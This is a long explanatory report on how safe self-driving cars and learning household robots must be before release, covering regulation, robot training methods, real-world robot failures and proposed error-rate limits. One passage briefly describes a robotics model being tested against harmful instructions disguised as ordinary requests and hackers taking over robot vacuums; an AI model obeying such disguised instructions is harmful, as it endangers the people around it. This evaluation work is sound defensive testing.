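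That reply only works if the machine is safer for the people who object. Suppose human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year in one district, and driverless cars would injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians would face 50% more risk so that occupants could be safer. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, and a model that counts only total injuries would not account for it.

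Waymo's record suggests that companies can avoid this tradeoff. Waymo reports that over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than human drivers would have had. Tesla's count of airbag crashes is a poor measure of harm to pedestrians and cyclists, since a car can badly injure a pedestrian without setting off its airbags.

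Even if every group becomes safer, some individuals will be hurt who would otherwise have been fine. A driverless car that runs a red light may kill someone a human driver would not have hit, while the people it saves elsewhere never find out. Society accepts this trade-off with airbags, which have killed a small number of people and saved many more. It is harder to accept when another year of testing would have removed the fault, because the victim was then harmed by the company's decision to release early.

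### Can a machine learn before release?

FSD has improved a great deal since 2020, but some updates made it worse, so improvement isn't guaranteed. How much a failure to improve matters depends on how safe the system is when released. A machine that stays 10% safer than people for years is disappointing, but it still prevents a tenth of the crashes on the miles it drives. A company most needs the promise of improvement to justify releasing a machine that is worse than people, but if that machine fails to improve, the public has accepted extra injuries and got nothing in return.

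Companies can also do much of the learning before release, by driving with trained employees, replaying recordings and simulating rare events. They therefore had options besides releasing a mediocre car in 2020 or waiting until 2040 for a nearly perfect one. Waymo's injury crash rate is now 82% below that of local human drivers. That passes RAND's 75% threshold for injuries, but Waymo has not yet passed the threshold for deaths. Waymo reached that injury rate with its own fleet, without selling the public a car that was barely better than average.

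Waymo's caution also had a downside, because a much larger fleet of equally safe cars would have prevented many more crashes. Its 271 million driverless miles are less than a hundredth of one per cent of the roughly three trillion miles that Americans drive each year. By Waymo's own figures, it has prevented about 55 crashes that would have seriously injured or killed someone.

FSD (Supervised) lies between private testing and full release. It is a reasonable way to learn as long as drivers pay attention, but the crash on Card Sound Road showed that Tesla could not assume they would.

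### What if a crash leads to a ban?

The people who argued for early release also worried about a backlash. Groves said that if the public was not ready for deaths, the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". Liu and colleagues raise this as an objection to RAND's recommendation, arguing that cars released under a lenient rule would still have many crashes and that people might overreact and refuse to use them.

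A hypothetical example shows how large this risk must be before waiting is better. Human drivers have 1,000 crashes a year. A machine takes over 10% of their travel, on which they would have had 100 crashes. If the machine's crash rate is r times the human rate, it avoids 100 × (1 − r) crashes a year. Its maker can release it now or keep testing it privately until year four.

| Year | Rate if released now | Crashes avoided | Rate if held until year four | Crashes avoided |
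|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 30 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 50 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 90 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Total | | 250 | | 120 |

Without a backlash, early release avoids more than twice as many crashes. Now suppose that it carries a chance p of a ban at the end of the first year, and that late release carries no such risk. Early release always avoids the first 10 crashes but avoids the other 240 only if there is no ban. On average it avoids

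10 + 240(1 − p)

crashes, which is more than 120 only if

p < 130/240 ≈ 0.54

So even a 50% chance of losing the whole programme would not quite justify waiting.

That conclusion changes if the machine is worse than human drivers in its first year. With a rate of 1.2, it causes 20 extra crashes that year instead of avoiding 10. If it then improves as before, it still avoids 220 crashes over the five years. But early release is then better only if −20 + 240(1 − p) is more than 120, so p must be below about 0.42. A ban would leave the country with 20 extra crashes and no benefit. A bad first year would also make a ban more likely, so p would probably be higher than in the earlier case, even though the highest acceptable p is lower.

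Other assumptions matter even more:

| Version of the example | Early release wins if p is below |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.54 |
| First year worse than human driving (1.2) | 0.42 |
| Private testing teaches nothing | 0.88 |
| Private testing teaches as much as release | 0.38 |
| Late release has a 20% chance of a ban after its first year | 0.60 |
| Counting 15 years instead of five | 0.11 |

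In the original figures, private testing provides two-thirds of the improvement that release would have provided by year four. If it provided all of that improvement, the machine held back from release would start at 0.3 and avoid 160 crashes, so waiting would do less harm.

The last row weakens the case for early release the most. From year six, both versions of the machine have a rate of 0.1 and avoid 90 crashes a year, so the head start prevents the same 130 crashes no matter how many years are counted. But a permanent ban leads to another 90 crashes every year. Over 15 years, a 12% chance of a ban is enough to make waiting better.

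The example keeps the machine's share of travel at 10%, whereas in RAND's scenarios a head start also brings in more users. If a permanent ban came soon after the 2020 release, almost none of the 1.1 million lives would be saved. Early release would then save more lives on average than waiting, which saves 580,000, only if the chance of such a ban was below about 47%. But a 20-year ban would end around 2040, when the cautious policy would have released the cars anyway. The risk of a long ban is therefore a strong reason to wait three years to fix known faults, but a weak reason to wait 20 years for perfection.

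Past cases don't give a reliable value for p. States stopped Uber and Cruise after serious crashes, but neither case ended the industry, and Waymo grew while Cruise was off the road. A company is therefore far more likely to lose its own programme than to end everyone's. If another company can provide the same trips, banning one careless maker may lead to few additional deaths, even though it ruins the maker.

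Even without a ban, low demand could also limit the benefits of early release. Few of the Americans Shariff and colleagues surveyed said they would ride in a car only slightly safer than the average driver. Such a car would account for a small share of travel at first, so it would prevent fewer crashes and learn more slowly.

### The threshold Britain chose

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, official safety principles will guide decisions on which self-driving vehicles may use British roads. The government must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Courts already judge human drivers by the same standard, which the UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls the legal benchmark for safe driving.

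Because the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, a car that met RAND's lowest threshold could still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains why ministers did not set a standard above careful and competent driving. Nobody had offered a measurable definition of a higher standard, and a stricter rule would probably delay cars that might save lives. This is close to RAND's argument, though the UK's minimum standard is higher. The government also decided against a numerical target, because trials in Britain will be too small for some years to show whether a car has met one.

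Officials will instead assess behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and responding to the emergency services. Under one of the ten draft principles, makers should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would count against the cars in the pedestrian example even though total injuries fell. The government must report every year on how the cars have performed. Britain will therefore authorise cars before crash statistics can prove that they meet the standard, and check the statistics afterwards.

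In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the chosen safety level and 39% opposed it. People in six government workshops were more willing to accept it once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. The consultation cites research by DG Cities, which found that a stricter standard could significantly increase public support. If so, a stricter standard might delay the first cars but attract more passengers later.

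The principles are not final. The consultation on them closed on 9 September 2026, and CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that it would receive the final statement in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). Companies don't have to wait for the final statement or the full system to offer self-driving taxi and bus services, because the parts of the Act that allow these services have already taken effect, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

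### German, UN, EU and American rules

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed a simpler test in 2017. It asked for a "positive balance of risk", meaning that the cars should cause less harm than human drivers. Shariff and colleagues point out that the test does not specify how much less. A car 10% safer than the average human driver could pass if its maker could prove the difference, but a promise to improve would not be enough for a car that was less safe than human drivers. The test is advisory and does not bind manufacturers.

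A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, with support from the EU, China, Japan, Britain and the United States, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, instead of a fixed set of tests, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. They must also have their safety management audited and keep reporting on performance after release.

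"Competent and careful" is open to interpretation here too. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it applies the idea, and no method is considered better than the others. One company might compare its cars with a model of an alert driver, and another with a list of good driving behaviours. UN delegates were still reviewing the guidance in September 2026.

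The United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object to the main regulation, No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the forum also adopted a second text for countries that use a different treaty, and each of them must turn it into domestic law before it has any force.

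Neither text covers FSD (Supervised). Driver assistance falls under a separate UN regulation, No. 171, in force since September 2024. Under it, the driver remains responsible and assistance "shall not adversely impact road safety" (UNECE (2024)). A manufacturer can therefore release software that would be dangerous on its own, as long as the software and driver together are no less safe than before. Of these rules, this one comes closest to allowing a machine to learn in public before it can perform as well as a person.

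| Rule | Minimum standard | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British safety principles | Careful and competent driver | Draft, final version due in 2027 |
| German ethics commission | Less harm than human drivers | Advice only |
| UN Regulation 185, driverless systems | Competent and careful driver | Objection period open until late January 2027 |
| UN Regulation 171, driver assistance | No adverse effect on road safety | In force |
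| US federal rules | None for driving performance | New rules in preparation |

The European Union has a regulation for driverless vehicles, but the United States has no federal equivalent, according to Sidley. In June 2026 the US transport department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The next month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was also working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to measure their performance, and eventually to develop repeatable tests. Until it does, a company can sell a driverless car without showing the agency that it drives as well as a person.

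## What do learning robots get wrong in everyday settings, and how do people react?

Robots that learn can now do a few practised jobs with a failure rate of about 3%, but the best general-purpose systems still fail more than half the time on varied real-world tasks. Nobody has published a comparable figure for homes. Robots already used around people have mostly caused other kinds of trouble, such as letting strangers see into homes, blocking people in wheelchairs and injuring hedgehogs. Owners have put up with a lot of badly done chores. Cities have stepped in mainly when a robot harmed or obstructed people or animals that gained nothing from it.

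### How a robot learns on the job

Most new robots start by copying people. Someone remotely operates the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The model is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When a robot learns by copying, a small mistake can leave it in a position that no demonstration covered, and its next movement is then likely to be worse.

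Engineers have two ways to deal with this after the robot starts work. A remote operator can watch and take over when something goes wrong, which gives the model examples of how to recover. The robot can also practise alone through reinforcement learning, in which training favours the actions that led to success. Either way, many robots can pool their recordings, as Tesla's cars do. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) argues that robots in homes and shops need this pooling because they keep encountering objects, layouts and requests that the original training did not cover, and any single robot encounters only a few.

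Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combined all of these sources of data. They work at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, and call their method RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, a person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes steps in. The researchers then train a second network, the value function, to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the estimate falls sharply when the robot makes a mistake. They score an action by its advantage:

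A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here r is the number of points for each step, o_t is what the robot observes at time t, V is the value function's estimate, and N is the number of steps considered. Suppose the robot seems to be 100 steps from finishing, so V is −100. Ten steps later, it seems to be 80 steps away. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = +10, because the robot has saved ten steps. If it had dropped the shirt and now seemed 150 steps away, the advantage would be −60.

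The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions, each with a label showing whether its advantage was high enough. Operators' corrections are always labeled "positive". When the robot goes back to work, engineers set the label to "positive", and the model produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

This roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of jobs finished per hour on the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. Amin and colleagues also tried to remove one error, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot folded the shirt properly 97% of the time.

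### From 19% failures to under 3%

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shows in more detail how failures can be useful. In its experiment, two-armed robots from the company AgiBot learned five jobs, with up to 96 robots learning one job together. The researchers first trained the robots on demonstrations and then on operators' corrections, which raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0%. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, without corrections.

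A person marked each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back. Successful attempts went into a store that all the robots shared. From each failed attempt, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions, ending a third of a second before the attempt was over. It then searched the store for moments when a robot had been in a similar situation and gone on to succeed. For each stored attempt it calculated the average distance between matching moments:

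c = (1/M) Σ ‖z_i − s_{p(i)}‖

In this formula, z_i describes the scene and the robot's posture at moment i of the failure, s_{p(i)} describes the matching moment of the success, and M is the number of moments compared. The software typically picked the ten closest matches, added a second of movement on either side, and used those clips more often in training. It used the failures only to choose which successes to practise, so the robots never copied the failed movements. Every robot then received the updated model.

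The researchers tested the result on two robots that had not contributed any training data, with 120 attempts at each job.

| Job | Failures before | Failures after | Robots that learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 1.7% | 0.8% | 16 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 14.2% | 1.7% | 16 |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 40.0% | 2.5% | 16 |
| Screwing together a stool | 18.3% | 6.7% | 32 |
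| Packing a phone box | 20.8% | 1.7% | 96 |
| Average | 19.0% | 2.7% | |

The flower result means little, since the robots only went from two failures to one. The drop from 48 failures to three in the charger result is far too large to be luck. But 120 attempts give only a rough estimate of a low failure rate. Two failures in 120 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 6%.

Learning also made some robots worse. When only eight robots contributed, success rates on the stool and phone-box jobs were lower after training than before. In another test, 16 robots learned to pack phone boxes without the search for relevant successes, and their success rate fell from 79% to 64%. Amin and colleagues' box-folding robots got through fewer boxes per hour after the first round of training, then about twice as many after the second. Owners of learning robots should therefore expect some regressions,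 as Tesla's customers have seen.

Both methods still need people to judge whether the robot succeeded and to reset the scene. During the 96-robot run, people also monitored safety. In a home, the family would have to do this work, or an employee looking through the robot's cameras. Families may not always judge correctly. Many of the people who watched Violette and colleagues' robot throw away a thermos counted it as a success, and a robot trained on such answers would keep making the same mistake.

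Rare failures are harder to learn from because there are few recordings of them. *F4R* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a robot's failures in simulation and lets the robot practise there before the new version returns to work. This is useful for dangerous mistakes, since nobody has to repeat them in the real world, but it depends on the simulated objects behaving like real ones.

### The best success rates of 2026

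The most impressive figure from a working site is a 96% success rate in Google DeepMind's trial with Mercedes-Benz, reported with the launch of the company's most capable model for controlling robots (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). At plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, a humanoid made by Apptronik took metal brackets from loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran.

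Without the number of attempts, it is hard to tell how often the robot fails. If it succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 20%, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to about 3% to 5%.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, but far less reliably. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models operated a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

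The same model did worse on real hardware. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, with 16 tasks for two-armed robots and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from its predecessor's 19.6% two months earlier. It was the first model in the test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 valid attempts.

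| Test | Setting | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five practised jobs, after fleet learning | Real robots at tables | 600 | 97.3% |
| Sorting brackets, Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Car production lines | Not disclosed | 96% |
| Ten varied tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulation | 100 | 61% |
| 16 varied tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra | Real robots at test stations | 480 | 41.2% |

The robots at the top of the table had trained for the exact job or did only one job, while those at the bottom had to handle variety. Success also varies widely between similar jobs. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It succeeded 40% of the time with a ziplock bag and 32% with a dustpan. A buyer who had watched it remove a bulb would not have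 known that it would probably fail to fit the new one.

These numbers will soon be out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks and reports the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground projects that, at the recent pace, the top system would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one leading real-robot test within a year. The pace may not hold, and the 43% includes tasks that a robot gets wrong as often as one time in five, which most owners would not consider good enough.

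### Why a home would be different

A family can't tell from the 96% or the 61% how often a robot would make mistakes in their kitchen. The factory robot did one job with known parts in a fixed place. The simulated humanoid faced more variety, but it couldn't break a real glass or fall on a real child. A robot in a home would face that variety too, and its mistakes would have consequences that neither test measured.

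Even a small share of unfamiliar work can dominate the result. If a robot spends a share w of its time on unfamiliar jobs, its overall failure rate is:

F = (1 − w) × F_familiar + w × F_unfamiliar

Suppose a robot fails at 2% of familiar jobs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and one job in ten is unfamiliar. Then its overall failure rate, F, is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%, more than three times the rate its maker would measure on familiar jobs. Nearly three-quarters of the failures come from unfamiliar jobs. Learning should gradually make more jobs familiar, but families also buy new things, move the furniture and have visitors, which can create unfamiliar ones.

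A success rate is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the failures in Amin and colleagues' box-folding test happened because the robot ran out of time, which would be a nuisance at worst. But a robot could knock over a lamp and then fold a shirt perfectly, and a test that scores only the shirt would record a success. XDOF's staff marked collisions and failed grasps separately, which is much more informative for anyone thinking of letting a robot near their children.

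Injuries are the hardest to measure. By the rule of three, 600 jobs without an injury would only show that the robot injures someone less than about once in 200 jobs. A household robot doing 20 jobs a day would do 200 in ten days.

### A stranger at the controls

NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the best-known attempt to sell such a robot to families. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that the first American homes would get NEO in late 2026, and that human operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully on its own. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot run by an operator in a virtual reality headset.

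When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before its launch in October 2025, a 1X employee controlled everything the robot did. NEO took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. People joked about the slowness, which harmed nobody. The more serious concern was that an operator would be looking around a customer's home through the robot's cameras.

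1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, openly told Stern that the company could not improve the product without customers' data. 1X lets owners decide when an operator may connect, put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the video, and lights on the robot show when someone else is in control. These safeguards are sensible, but the family has to trust that they work. They also limit learning, because operators cannot correct the robot in rooms they are not allowed to see.

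Robots also make mistakes when a person controls them. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people did the five jobs by controlling the robots remotely and failed about 19% of the time, compared with under 3% for the trained robots. Those people would surely have packed a phone box without trouble using their own hands, but remote control is clumsy. A customer who pays for a human operator because the robot is unreliable may still end up with a broken cup.

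NEO's hardware has improved faster than the evidence of what it can do alone. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes new hands that sense touch and control their grip, but notes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. Buyers can't easily judge that autonomy from advertising. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of the robot makers' most-watched videos in October 2026. Three were labelled as autonomous, all from the American company Figure. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and the site could not check the one from 1X. None indicated when a person was steering. Someone who buys a robot after watching a person operate it will probably be less patient with the mistakes it makes on its own.

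### Robot vacuums and the camera problem

Robot vacuums have been in homes for more than 20 years. Many follow fixed rules and learn little beyond the floor plan, but they show how families react to a machine that regularly makes mistakes. Their most notorious mistake is running over a pet's mess and spreading it through the house. Only the owners suffer from this error. They were furious, but many of their stories were shared as comedy, and people kept buying the machines.

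iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba, treated the problem as one to learn from. In 2021 it released the Roomba j7, which had a camera and software trained to recognise pet waste, and it promised to replace any that failed to avoid solid waste in the first year. This is close to an ideal response to a minor error: the company admitted the fault, trained the machine to avoid it and paid when the training failed.

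But a company needs pictures of people's floors to train a camera to recognise what lies on them. In December 2022 MIT Technology Review revealed that workers in Venezuela who labelled images for a contractor had shared some from test versions of the j7 in online groups. Some of these showed a woman on the toilet. The people in the pictures were paid testers or employees who had agreed to let the robots record them. Some testers later told the magazine that they felt misled because they had not realised that humans would look at the recordings. iRobot said it would stop working with the contractor.

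The feature that fixed one mistake helped cause another, and people took the second far more seriously. Nobody can take back a photograph from the internet the way they can clean a soiled carpet, and a robot that cleaned better would not have helped the woman in the picture.

In May 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in American homes. One family in Minnesota heard theirs shout racist abuse through its speaker, according to Australia's ABC News. The father, Daniel Swenson, put it in the garage and never switched it on again. Ecovacs blamed reused passwords and promised a security update. Researchers had already warned that an attacker could get around the code protecting the camera.

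The Ecovacs case shows how quickly an owner's tolerance can end. Swenson's vacuum could presumably still clean, and the company offered to make it more secure, but he had no reason to give it another chance. A humanoid with the same weakness would be worse, because an intruder could move its arms. In September 2025, two security researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone nearby take control of several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree over Bluetooth. An infected robot could then pass the attack on to others within range.

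Makers are also testing whether people can talk a robot into doing harm. Google DeepMind released a set of several hundred harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests. According to 凤凰网科技, the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier model made for robots. That is a large improvement, but it addresses a different danger from the vacuum takeovers, which did not require persuading the software.

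### Mowers and hedgehogs

Robot lawnmowers can injure animals that the mowers' owners never see. Hedgehogs are active at night and often roll into a ball instead of running away. In a 2021 study, the Danish biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 mowers on dead hedgehogs. Every mower had to touch the hedgehog before reacting. Some then turned away without leaving a mark, while others cut deeply.

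The Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research in Berlin later collected reports of 370 hedgehogs found with cuts in Germany over about 16 months. Nearly half of them died. The reports show that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory, but they can't be used to calculate an injury rate per robotic mower, because grass trimmers may have caused some of the cuts and nobody knows how many injured hedgehogs died unseen.

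Cologne responded in 2024 by banning robot mowers from running at night, and other German cities have since done the same. The ban lets people keep their mowers and causes them little inconvenience, because they can cut the grass just as well in the afternoon. The ban also doesn't depend on anyone improving the software. Rasmussen worked with manufacturers and other researchers on a standard test with artificial hedgehogs, which would let buyers compare mowers and give manufacturers a reason to improve them.

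A mower that learned to recognise hedgehogs could eventually make the night ban unnecessary. But it would have difficulty learning from its own failures, because it may not detect that it has hit anything and its owner may be asleep. Fleet learning would miss this kind of error unless somebody looked for it.

### Delivery robots on the pavement

Delivery robots' mistakes affect people who didn't order anything. The robots carry food or parcels along the pavement, usually at walking pace, and remote operators help when they get stuck. Pedestrians have to walk around them without benefiting from the delivery.

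San Francisco restricted the robots before they had much of a record. In December 2017 the city limited each company to three robots, with nine allowed citywide, kept them to industrial areas with few pedestrians, and required a person to stay close by. Supporters of the rules argued that pavements are for people. No serious injury had prompted the rules, so they were more a decision about who should have the space than a reaction to errors.

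Two years later in Pittsburgh, a Starship Technologies robot made an obvious mistake. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when the robot stopped on the sloping kerb she needed to reach the pavement, leaving her stuck in the road as the lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial, then let it resume after a review.

The robot moved slowly, hit nobody and may well have been following a rule to wait at the kerb. It was dangerous for Ackerman, though it would have been only a nuisance to most pedestrians, and an average rate of injuries per mile would not have shown that difference. Engineers can teach a robot to keep ramps clear, but only if they recognise that blocking one is a serious failure.

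In December 2021, Toronto's council banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes until the city could decide how to regulate them. Disability advocates had warned that the robots would obstruct blind people and wheelchair users. The company Tiny Mile, which had been delivering meals there with small pink robots, had to stop. The ban applied to every company's robots, regardless of how well they worked.

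Robots sometimes hit people. In September 2024, a Starship robot knocked down an employee at Arizona State University, according to a police report published by 404 Media. In late 2025, Chicago resident Josh Robertson started a petition to halt the city's trial of delivery robots until the public had seen safety and accessibility data. Thousands of people signed it. The petition did not end the trial, but in early 2026 Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the robots expand into his ward after polling residents.

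The companies published very little data that cities could use to calculate crash rates, so cities made these decisions without them, and Robertson's demand for data was reasonable. Cities also have an easier decision than they do with robotaxis. A safer robotaxi may replace a dangerous human driver, whereas a pavement robot often replaces a courier on a bicycle or in a car, who posed little danger to the pedestrians the robot now annoys on the pavement. The best argument for the robots is that they take some cars off the road, but that benefit is hard for wheelchair users on the pavement to see.

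### Strength and trust

Humanoids are far stronger than vacuums, and the most serious allegation about them comes from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure. In November 2025 he sued the company in federal court in California, claiming that it had fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. He also said that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door while an employee stood nearby. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance and that his claims were false.

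The lawsuit does not describe an injured customer, and a complaint gives only one side of a dispute. But if the refrigerator incident happened as he described it, it is better evidence of the risk to a family than thousands of folded shirts. A robot strong enough to lift a person or carry heavy shopping can hurt someone with one wrong movement, even if such movements are rare. 1X has tried to limit that danger by giving NEO a light body, soft coverings and motors that pull on tendons, and by not letting it handle very hot, heavy or sharp things. These choices make the robot's mistakes less harmful but also make it less useful.

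Surveys suggest that people's acceptance of robots depends heavily on the job. In a European Commission survey published in 2025, more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and artificial intelligence at work positively, but 84% thought they needed careful management. In a 2012 Commission survey, 60% chose the care of children, elderly people and people with disabilities when asked where robots should be banned. That was long before anyone could order a humanoid robot, and opinion may have changed. But companies now hope to sell home robots for this kind of care, where a grip weak enough to drop a cup can also cause a robot to drop a person.

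## What error rates could a learning robot be allowed?

A household robot could reasonably be allowed to fail at a chore every other day, and to break something once or twice a year if its maker pays for the damage. But an injury rate that sounds negligible for one home could mean several people injured a day across a large fleet, so the limits have to depend on how serious an error is. None of the main safety rules in Europe or the United States sets numerical limits of this kind. Most of the evidence for where to set them comes from self-driving cars, and applying it to robots is largely inference.

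### What 99% success would mean

Take an invented robot that does 50 tasks a day and succeeds at 99% of them, slightly better than the best practised robots of 2026. Suppose that one failure in 100 breaks something and one in 10,000 injures someone. The number of events of each kind is:

events per day = N × t × f × s

Here N is the number of robots, t is the number of tasks each robot does in a day, f is the share of tasks that fail, and s is the share of failures that have that consequence.

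| Event | One robot | 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Failed task | Every 2 days | 50,000 a day |
| Something broken | Every 200 days | 500 a day |
| Someone injured | Every 55 years | 5 a day |

Most owners would never see an injury and could honestly recommend the robot to their friends, even though its maker would receive reports of 1,800 injuries a year.

The success rate alone shows none of this. Another robot with the same 99% success rate could injure someone in one of every 1,000 failures, and a fleet of the same size would then injure 50 people a day. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would not necessarily reduce the harm, because training tends to correct common failures first, and about 9,900 of every 10,000 failures in the example are harmless.

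Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year at the human crash rate in Waymo's cities would be in an injury crash about every 27 years. By that measure, the invented robot is about half as dangerous as driving. But far more people need to drive than need a machine to fold their laundry, so the injury rate alone is not enough to decide what error rate the robot could be allowed.

### Setting limits by severity

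The limit on a learning robot's error rate should depend on who bears the harm, whether they agreed to the risk, whether the harm is reversible, and how often a person doing the same job would cause it. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has a similar list for deciding which kinds of machine need the strictest checks before sale. The European Commission must consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it could affect, how often they are exposed, and whether they can avoid it. The list leaves out consent and the harm that people already cause, which are both central to the arguments about Tesla and Waymo.

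When a robot folds a shirt badly, the only person affected is the owner, who accepted such mistakes by buying the robot and can refold the shirt. People fold shirts badly too. No authority needs to limit how often these errors happen, as long as owners know what they are buying and can return it. Tesla's customers keep paying for software that they regularly have to correct, and robot vacuums have sold well for two decades despite their mistakes. But an error that is a nuisance to one person can be much worse for another, as when the delivery robot in Pittsburgh trapped a wheelchair user in the road. An error's class should therefore depend on how badly it could harm the most vulnerable person likely to be there.

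Money can make up for most property damage. At an average of $30 per breakage, the maker of the invented robot would owe each household about $55 a year, which gives the maker a reason to reduce breakages even if no regulator sets a maximum rate. But money can't replace a family heirloom, and a neighbour whose ceiling the robot floods never agreed to the risk. Nor can money undo a leak of private pictures from the robot's cameras. Such leaks are as hard to reverse as many injuries, so they deserve a similarly strict limit. The evidence from cars is of little use here because it mostly concerns crashes between vehicles on public roads.

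Injuries need a comparison with the person whom the robot replaces:

highest acceptable rate = h / m

In this formula, h is how often a person doing the job injures someone else, and m is how many times safer the robot has to be. Surveys about cars in South Korea and China suggest that m is between 2.4 and 4 for injuries. If human carers injure one patient in every 10,000 lifts and m is 4, a lifting robot could be allowed to injure one in every 40,000.

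For laundry, h is close to zero, since people who fold clothes almost never hurt anyone else. Under the formula, the robot could then cause almost no injuries, however convenient it is. People do get hurt cooking and cleaning windows, and a robot that takes over these jobs spares them that risk. But it may shift the risk from an adult who chose to climb a ladder to a child who is in the room. As with driverless cars and pedestrians, a drop in total injuries would not by itself make the robot acceptable to the people whose risk went up.

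An acceptable rate is hardest to set for deaths. If one injury in 1,000 were fatal, the hypothetical fleet would kill someone about every 200 days. Arizona suspended Uber's tests after a single death, and California suspended Cruise after one severe injury, so officials would probably stop a household robot just as quickly. If a fleet of 100,000 robots were limited to one death every ten years, it would have to run for about 30 years without a death to show that it met the limit. The practical alternative is to require the maker to show that the robot's design prevents likely failures from killing anyone, for example because the robot is light and never carries boiling water. A robot that prevented more deaths than it caused might still deserve an exception, but its maker would have to prove the benefit.

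| Severity class | Possible limit | What cars show | What is inferred for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | Whatever owners accept, with a right to return the robot | Owners keep paying for software that errs | They will be as patient with a robot at home |
| Property damage | Whatever the maker can afford to compensate | Very little | Payment makes up for most breakages |
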